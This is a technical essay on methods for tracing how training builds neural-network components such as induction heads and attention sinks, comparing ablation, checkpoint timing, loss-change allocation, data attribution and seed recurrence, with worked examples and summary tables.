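$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2.$$

Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, and the loss has the same slope in each, $-(1-a-b)$, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. If we hold $b$ at zero, $a$ rises to 1 and the final loss is still zero. The network doesn't need $b$, but in the ordinary run $b$ grew only because its growth lowered the loss.

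The second component also speeds up learning, as the extra induction heads did. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error shrinks by 20% per step when both components can change and by 10% when only one can. After ten steps, the error is 0.11 with both and 0.35 with one.

Conversely, a network can need a structure that the loss did not produce. In the first history of the two-weight network, $w$ starts at 1 and training raises only $u$, so the value of $w$ does not come from the loss. Holding $w$ at zero would still leave the loss at 0.5. The table summarizes these examples.

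| Component | Ablation damage | Cost of holding it at zero during training | Built by the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the cancelling pair | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Either of two that share a job | 0.125 | 0 | Yes |
| $w$, starting at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $w$, starting at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

Suppression separates the first two rows from the last two, which ablation can't reliably do. But neither measurement shows which components the loss built. For that, we need to know more about the ordinary run, such as whether the structure was there at the start. Syntactic attention appeared suddenly thousands of steps into training, so the last row doesn't describe it.

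Accuracy on new images is also an imperfect guide to what the training loss favoured. A unit that helps a network memorise its training images lowers the training loss but may make the network worse at classifying new ones. Suppressing such units would then improve accuracy even though training had selected them. The loss may therefore have favoured selective neurons despite the gain on Tiny ImageNet, and comparing training losses would be a better test.

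A more direct test of selection removes the structure's benefit and checks whether the structure still forms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a way to reduce the benefit of induction heads. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. The change weakens the pressure to form induction heads but may not eliminate it, because matching and copying could still help with other tokens.

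Researchers can also supply the structure's function by other means. When they gave attention heads a gate, for example, most attention sinks failed to form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a separate copying module to language models with 1.7 billion parameters. On repeated random sequences of 128 tokens, the rest of the model had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, and the models with the module copied better. This is good evidence that most induction heads normally form because copying lowers the loss. The four that still formed may do something the module can't, or may have become useful before the module did.

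## Reading a component's origin from the training record

Removing a structure's benefit and retraining is the most direct test of selection, but each question needs a new training run. Researchers can get part of the answer from a record of the ordinary run, if one was kept. Checkpoints can show whether a component existed before its present use, gradients can show how much its weights helped lower the loss, and the training data can show which texts shaped those weights.

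### Whether the component came before its use

A timing test measures, at every checkpoint, how closely the component matches its present form and how much the network relies on it for its present role. If training selected the component for that role, the two measures should rise together. If the network co-opted it, the form should appear before ablating the component does any damage on the task.

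Form and use need separate measurements, because a network holds much information that its later layers don't use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared the two at eight checkpoints in each of seven language models. They split a layer's activations into candidate parts, then searched for a small selection that preserved either the activations themselves or the model's predictions. Preserving the activations typically took 73.0% of the candidates, while preserving the predictions took 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Finding information at an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the network was using it.

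*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one kind of input. The paper uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down the activations of all 32 checkpoints at once. For a given input, each feature has a single strength across all checkpoints. It also has a separate vector at each checkpoint, whose length measures how strongly the feature is present there.

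The random starting weights already contained some features, which respond to particular tokens. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If induction only began to matter when these induction features appeared, the previous-token features must first have formed for some other reason, such as predicting a word from the two before it.

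But the dates depend on what is measured. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked at attention patterns instead and found that Pythia-1B already had induction heads at step 3,000. The models differ in size, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a gap between two dates means little if they were measured in different ways.

The crosscoder can also make a feature look older than it is. Most features rotated so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. A later layer tuned to a feature's old direction would then have received almost no signal from it. The crosscoder still treats the old and new directions as one feature because they respond to the same inputs. A feature present at step 0 therefore needn't be an existing structure that training co-opted.

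### Components that change roles

A component may have had a different role earlier in training. Xu examined about ten checkpoints in each of three models with roughly a billion active parameters: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. At each checkpoint, Xu identified induction heads by how much more they attended to the token they should copy than to other tokens. Of the heads identified at either the first checkpoint that had any or the final one, only 29% to 33% were identified at both.

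In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads early in training attended to the right token 165 and 156 times as much as to others. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. Some heads that stopped copying became attention sinks, and ablating them no longer hurt the model's copying. Others came to attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a step towards finding what to copy, and ablating those still did damage. Someone who saw only the final checkpoint would have no reason to suspect that a sink head had once been an induction head.

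A component can also keep doing the same thing while the network around it changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how Pythia-1B makes a verb agree with its subject when other words stand between them. Early in training, head 7 of layer 15 carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, head 7 of layer 13 carried most of it, and the neurons involved increasingly fed that head instead. If a neuron's role includes the later components it works through, a neuron that formed while feeding the first head would be co-opted when it began feeding the second. However, the analysis chose the top 32 neurons separately at each checkpoint, so some of the shift may come from different neurons being chosen.

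A late stage of training can hide much of this history. Li and Subramani looked for the components behind the indirect-object task in OLMo-2-1B. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, at about 4 trillion, these components scored between 50% and 70% on a measure of how much the task needed them. After another 51 billion tokens of selected data with a falling learning rate, they scored between 9% and 13%. Ablating only the finished model would not have revealed the earlier reliance, which lasted for almost the whole run.

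### How gradual growth can look like co-option

Selection can begin long before anyone can detect the component's use. Return to the network whose output is $uwx$, and suppose both weights start at 0.01. With very small steps they grow together. By the time each has reached 0.1, $w$ is ten times its original size, entirely because of its present role. Yet the damage from zeroing it is only

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.1 \times 0.1)^2 \approx 0.01.$$

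The weights take about as long to grow from 0.1 to 0.71, where the damage is 0.375. A researcher who could detect the larger weight but not a damage of 0.01 would conclude that the structure came first and then suddenly became useful.

Strict pass-or-fail measures exaggerate this effect. A common test of memorisation requires a model to reproduce 32 tokens of a passage in a row. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it passes 3% of the time. At 0.98, it passes 52% of the time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Don't Forget!* that the strict test lags behind the learning in Pythia-1B. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model already predicted over 80% of the tokens correctly in passages it would eventually memorise.

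The opposite error is also possible, because an average over many skills can rise smoothly even when each skill is learned suddenly. Biderman and colleagues cite Kangaslahti and others, who found such hidden jumps by splitting the loss by type of example.

One of Xu's heads, which became the strongest induction head in Pythia-1B, shows how hard a real case can be. The middle column below gives the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions in which the head's output varies across inputs.

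| Training tokens (billions) | Directions used | Attention to the right token, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

At 0.54 billion tokens the head was producing varied output but wasn't yet attending to the token it would later copy. It may have had a different function that induction later replaced, or it may have been partway towards becoming an induction head. The participation ratio can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't depend on whether the output lowers the loss. The table also has no measurements between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, when the head acquired its role, although the Pythia release includes two checkpoints from that period.

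Examining those two checkpoints would narrow the timing, but measuring the part of the gradient that comes through the component's present role would help more. If that part was already pushing the weights steadily in the right direction when the component's use in that role was still too small to detect, the early growth is evidence of selection.

### Crediting the fall in loss to individual weights

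Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed a way to add up such pushes over a whole run. Their method, loss-change allocation, multiplies each weight's gradient by the distance the weight actually moved:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t) \approx \sum_i A_{t,i}, \qquad A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big).$$

A negative $A_{t,i}$ means weight $i$ helped to lower the loss at step $t$, and a positive one means it helped to raise it. Summing over steps gives the weight's total credit, and summing these totals over a component's weights gives the component's total credit. The gradient is for the loss on the whole training set, even though a minibatch determined the step.

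The simple formula can be badly wrong because the slope changes during a step. In the two-weight network with $w = 1$ and $u = 0$, the slope for $u$ is −1. The formula gives a step that takes $u$ to 1 a credit of −1, but the loss falls by only 0.5. Across nine combinations of network and optimiser, Lan and colleagues found that the formula overestimated the total fall by 75% to more than 4,000%. They therefore averaged the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example, these slopes are −1, −0.5 and 0, so the credit is (−1 − 2 + 0)/6 = −0.5, which matches the actual change in loss. In their networks, this method reduced the error to less than 0.3%, with smaller sub-steps where necessary.

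With both weights trainable and very small steps, the method separates two histories that ablation can't. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-uw)^2$, as before. If training starts at $w = 1$ and $u = 0$, then $w^2 - u^2$ stays at 1. We can therefore write $w = \cosh s$ and $u = \sinh s$, with $s$ rising from 0 to 0.722, where $uw = 1$. The part of the fall credited to $w$ is

$$\int (1-uw)\,u\;dw = \int_0^{0.722} (1 - \sinh s \cosh s)\,\sinh^2 s\;ds \approx 0.044,$$

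which is about 9% of the total fall of 0.5. The other 91% goes to $u$. Starting from $w = 0$ and $u = 1$ reverses the shares.

| Start | End | Fall credited to $w$ | Fall credited to $u$ | Damage from zeroing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=1$, $u=0$ | $w=1.27$, $u=0.79$ | 0.044 (9%) | 0.456 (91%) | 0.5 |
| $w=0$, $u=1$ | $w=0.79$, $u=1.27$ | 0.456 (91%) | 0.044 (9%) | 0.5 |

If training selected a component, its weights should receive substantial credit while the component takes shape. If the network co-opted it, most of the credit should go to the later weights that learned to use it. The 9% in the first row correctly reflects some reshaping, since the loss enlarged $w$ from 1 to 1.27, but most of that weight was already there.

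However, a component's credit in one run does not tell us how training would have gone if that component had been frozen. If we freeze $w$ at 1 in the first run, $u$ gets all the credit and the loss still falls to zero, so the 0.044 from $w$ was unnecessary. Lan and colleagues found a more surprising case in ResNet-20, an image classifier. Over the whole of training, the first and last layers moved in directions that raised the loss. When they froze the first layer at its random starting values, its neighbours reduced the loss by less and the network did no better. When they froze the last layer, its neighbours also reduced the loss by less, but the final loss improved, so no layer's credit in the original run would have predicted both results.

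The total also combines credit for different roles. Suppose training first raises $w$ for an output that is later removed, as in one of the earlier two-weight histories. The ordinary calculation gives $w$ full credit for that early fall in loss. To test whether $w$ was selected for its present role, a researcher has to use the gradient of the present task's loss instead. That gradient gives $w$ no credit while $u$ is zero, which correctly identifies $w$ as co-opted.

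In practice, the credits are small differences between large opposing amounts. Only 50% to 58% of the weights helped at a typical step in the networks Lan and colleagues studied. The method also requires computing the gradient over the whole training set several times per step, and Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image classifiers.

Eichin and colleagues use a more recent version that is exact for AdamW and also divides the credit among training examples. For a text $x$, the change in loss at one step is

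$$\ell(\theta_{t+1};x) - \ell(\theta_t;x) = -\,\Phi_t(x)^\top\Big(\sum_{z} q_t^{z} + q_t^{\text{momentum}} + q_t^{\text{decay}}\Big).$$

Here $\Phi_t(x)$ is the gradient for $x$ averaged along the step, and each $q$ is a part of the update that AdamW subtracts from the weights. Each training example $z$ in the batch contributes one part, as do the running average of earlier gradients and weight decay. Restricting the vectors to a component's weights gives the component's share.

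An exact sum needs every step and the optimiser's internal averages, neither of which Pythia's developers released. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated a single update at each available checkpoint, leaving out momentum and estimating the squared gradients from other data. This shows which way each text would push at that point in training, but not how much it contributed to the whole run. They found that updates from other data tended to undo the memorisation of passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, but had little effect on average on memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer. Repetition may therefore have been necessary to keep the more frequent passages memorised, whatever caused the model to memorise them initially.

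### Tracing a head back to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training examples make a particular head form. Their method needs the head's weights $\theta^c$ and a probe $f$, a number that measures how well the head does its job. For an induction head, the probe is how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it should copy in random repeated sequences. For a head that attends to the previous token, it is the average attention to that token. The influence of a training example $z$ is

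$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta^c}\, \ell(z)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta^c} f .$$

The first gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the head's weights, and the last gives the direction that would improve the head's score. $H$ is the matrix of the loss's curvature in those weights, and its inverse accounts for weights moving further where the loss is flatter. Suppose there is a single weight, the example's loss has a slope of −0.2, the probe has a slope of 3 and the curvature is 2. The influence is 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.3, and the positive sign means that emphasizing the example more in training should strengthen the head.

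The full curvature matrix is too large to invert, so the method approximates it from much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which they aren't while a head is still forming. The scores are therefore best regarded as predictions that need testing.

Chen, Luo and Pan tested them by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the official settings, data order and random seeds. In the smallest model, for example, the induction heads form between about steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the researchers scored all 1,024,000 examples from that period and selected the 100,000 with the most influence. In one experiment they deleted the selected examples by blocking their gradients, and in another they inserted extra copies at step 900. They changed no more than about 10% of the examples for each model, and ran controls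 that deleted or duplicated the same number of random examples.

Deleting the influential examples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The random controls had almost no effect. This held for both kinds of head and all four sizes. Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and strings of apparent garbage. Repetition alone didn't explain their effect, because a stricter control, matched for type of text and repeated two- and three-token phrases, had a smaller effect.

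The heads eventually reached similar scores after both deletion and duplication, so the selected examples evidently affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. To see why, suppose the deleted tenth of the data supplied half of the push on a single weight moving from 0 toward 1. (In these models, the top tenth accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.) If the remaining distance shrinks by 5% per step instead of 10%, the weight still ends at 1, but it takes 90 steps instead of 44 to come within 0.01 of it.

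Convergence therefore implies that no small set of examples was necessary, and Chen, Luo and Pan call the heads' formation a collective property of the training data. This description also fits the timing of influential examples, which were spread evenly through the period, with no burst before the heads appeared. Examples from early or late in the period also worked about equally well when substituted into the middle of it. The heads' scores even rose noticeably when the gradients from a random 95% of the examples were blocked.

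The convergence doesn't show that the heads would have formed if copying had been useless. Deleting a tenth of the examples leaves many others that reward copying, and deleting 95% at random leaves the mixture of text unchanged. The deletions also applied only while the heads were forming, so later training on ordinary text may have helped close the gap. Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss, as in an experiment described earlier, comes closer to removing the benefit of copying.

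If training selected a head for copying, the most influential examples should be ones where copying lowers the loss, and they mostly appear to be. If the network co-opted the head, examples that reward some earlier role should have shaped it, and removing examples that reward copying should barely change its form. The method can mislead because the probe measures only the head's present role, while an example's gradient reflects everything the head does on that example. A LaTeX file might strengthen an induction head by rewarding bracket matching, if the two tasks need similar weights. Splitting the example's loss by token would help rule this out by showing whether the gradient came from tokens the model could have copied.

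Attribution to one head is also less specific than the formula implies. In the 14-million-parameter model, examples chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, and had much less effect on heads of other kinds. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. The training data seem to explain why a model has induction heads better than they explain why a particular head is one. The formula also leaves out indirect effects, such as an example that strengthens an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

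The useful patterns carried over between models. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model write programs that generated text imitating the influential examples, then added that text to new training runs. Text based on the 14-million-parameter network's examples raised the head's score in the 160-million-parameter network from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the larger network's own examples raised it only to 0.521.

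Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, connect heads to data without specifying a role beforehand. They make many small random changes to one head's weights $w$, keeping them near their trained values $w^*$, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the random changes favour low loss. A head scores higher if its weights must be set more precisely. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, the heads' scores were similar early in training and then diverged by head type. Two induction heads finished with nearly the same score on general text, but one scored clearly higher on code, and ablation confirmed that it mattered more for patterns of punctuation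 and symbols.

That suggests code helped shape one of the two heads, but sensitivity at a checkpoint measures present reliance, and a co-opted head could become just as sensitive to code after it formed. Like the influence formula, the calculation assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the exact figures.

### Recurrence across random seeds

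Another test is to repeat the whole run with new random seeds and count how often the structure appears. Recurrence is evidence against the structure being an accident of one run. If it appears in ten out of ten runs, we can be 95% confident that it would appear in at least 74% of runs under the same settings, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

When a structure recurs across seeds under the same settings, the loss, data, architecture and optimiser are all unchanged, so any of them could cause the recurrence. Co-opted structures can also recur if training regularly builds them for one role and then reuses them for another. Selection predicts that a structure will usually recur, but most of the alternatives predict this too.

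In the modular-addition networks of Sager and colleagues, the optimiser was responsible for how many neurons performed the computation. This difference mattered when they retrained the networks on subtraction. Networks with concentrated circuits, which use fewer neurons, needed 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for those with distributed circuits and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. When both optimisers started from the same trained network, the distributed version adapted more slowly with all five seeds. A researcher who had trained only one kind of network might have concluded that the addition task requires its recurring form.

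The architecture's effect is harder to isolate. Xu found no attention sinks in the first two layers of any of the three models, at any checkpoint, and attributed this to the architecture. This may be right, since those layers come before the network has done much to mark the first token. But the three models also shared a training objective, and sinks could be absent from those layers because they would never lower the loss there. Pythia-1B had no sinks in any layer at its first checkpoint, so their absence from the first two layers at that stage is not evidence of a restriction specific to those layers. A researcher could clamp a first-layer head to a sink pattern and see whether the model trains as well as before.

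What counts as the same structure also matters. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and others in which the general mechanisms behind several tasks stayed consistent across training and model sizes, while the neurons involved kept changing. They conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron is usually too specific. A claim that models trained on ordinary text develop induction heads is much more likely to hold across seeds.

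To find out what causes a recurring structure, researchers have to vary the settings one at a time. If the structure persists when the architecture and optimiser change but disappears when the loss no longer rewards its role, selection is the best explanation.

### The case for studying training

In a position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should explain how training produces a model's behaviour, instead of leaving developers to correct faults in the finished model. They point out that an account of the training process can apply to every model that process produces, whereas an analysis of one set of weights may apply only to that model.

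They propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, changing course during training if the property is unwanted, and designing a training procedure that reliably gives the desired result. None of these proves understanding, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, but a theory that allows no predictions explains very little.

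They cite induction heads as the main success of research on mechanisms. Several groups have followed these heads through training, altered their development and linked them to in-context learning in different settings. They also cite class-selective neurons as a structure that researchers misunderstood until early training was examined. The evidence that those neurons are vestigial is less secure than this account implies.

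Biderman and colleagues consider the objection that engineering works well enough without a theory of training. They reply that fixes made without one often fail to carry over to a new model or a larger scale. Another objection is that training may be too complicated and random to have a theory. They cite scaling laws, which predict a model's final loss from its size and the amount of computation, as evidence that partial theories are possible.

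Their argument is strongest for questions about origins, which researchers can't answer from the finished model alone. It is weaker for questions about what a model does now, where an experiment on the final weights may be enough. Their emphasis on prediction is useful in either case. A claim that training selected a head for copying becomes much more convincing if a researcher correctly predicts which change to the data will delay the head, and by roughly how much.

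### Tests and verdicts

The table gives each test's expected result if nothing misleading happens. For a vestigial component, "the role" means its former role.

| Test | Selected | Co-opted | Vestigial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the final network | Damage | Damage | Usually little damage |
| Timing across checkpoints | Form and use grow together | Form comes before the present use | Use grows, then disappears |
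| Loss-change allocation for the role | Large credit while the component forms | Little credit while it forms | Large credit early, little later |
| Deleting examples that reward the role | Forms later or more weakly | Forms much as usual | Forms later or more weakly |
| New random seeds | Usually recurs | May recur | May recur |
| Suppressing the component in training | Cost varies | Cost varies | Cost varies |
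| Removing the role's benefit | Mostly fails to form | Forms much as usual | Mostly fails to form |

A by-product has no role at any checkpoint, so ablating it should do little damage at any of them, and the tests that depend on a role don't apply to it.

### When only the final weights are available

Without checkpoints or training data, researchers can directly use only the first test in the table. If the developer has released both a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version, these can partly substitute because they are two checkpoints of one run. Comparing them can show whether a component existed before fine-tuning, as it did for the direction linked to backtracking, but not why pretraining produced it.

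Researchers can also initialise a network of the same design with random weights and look for the structure there. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which standard methods found plausible-looking features in untrained networks. If the structure appears without training, the loss can't be why networks of this kind have it. If the structure is absent, the result is less informative, because training could still have built it for a role other than its current one.

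A third option is to study a similar model with a public training record, such as Pythia or OLMo, or to train a small one. Synthetic text transferred from a 14-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one, which gives some reason to think that findings about common heads carry over. The comparison becomes less reliable as the models' data, architecture and optimiser diverge, and it can't recover the history of an individual head. If a component appears in only one model, a researcher who has only the final weights can show that the network relies on it, but its origin remains an open question.
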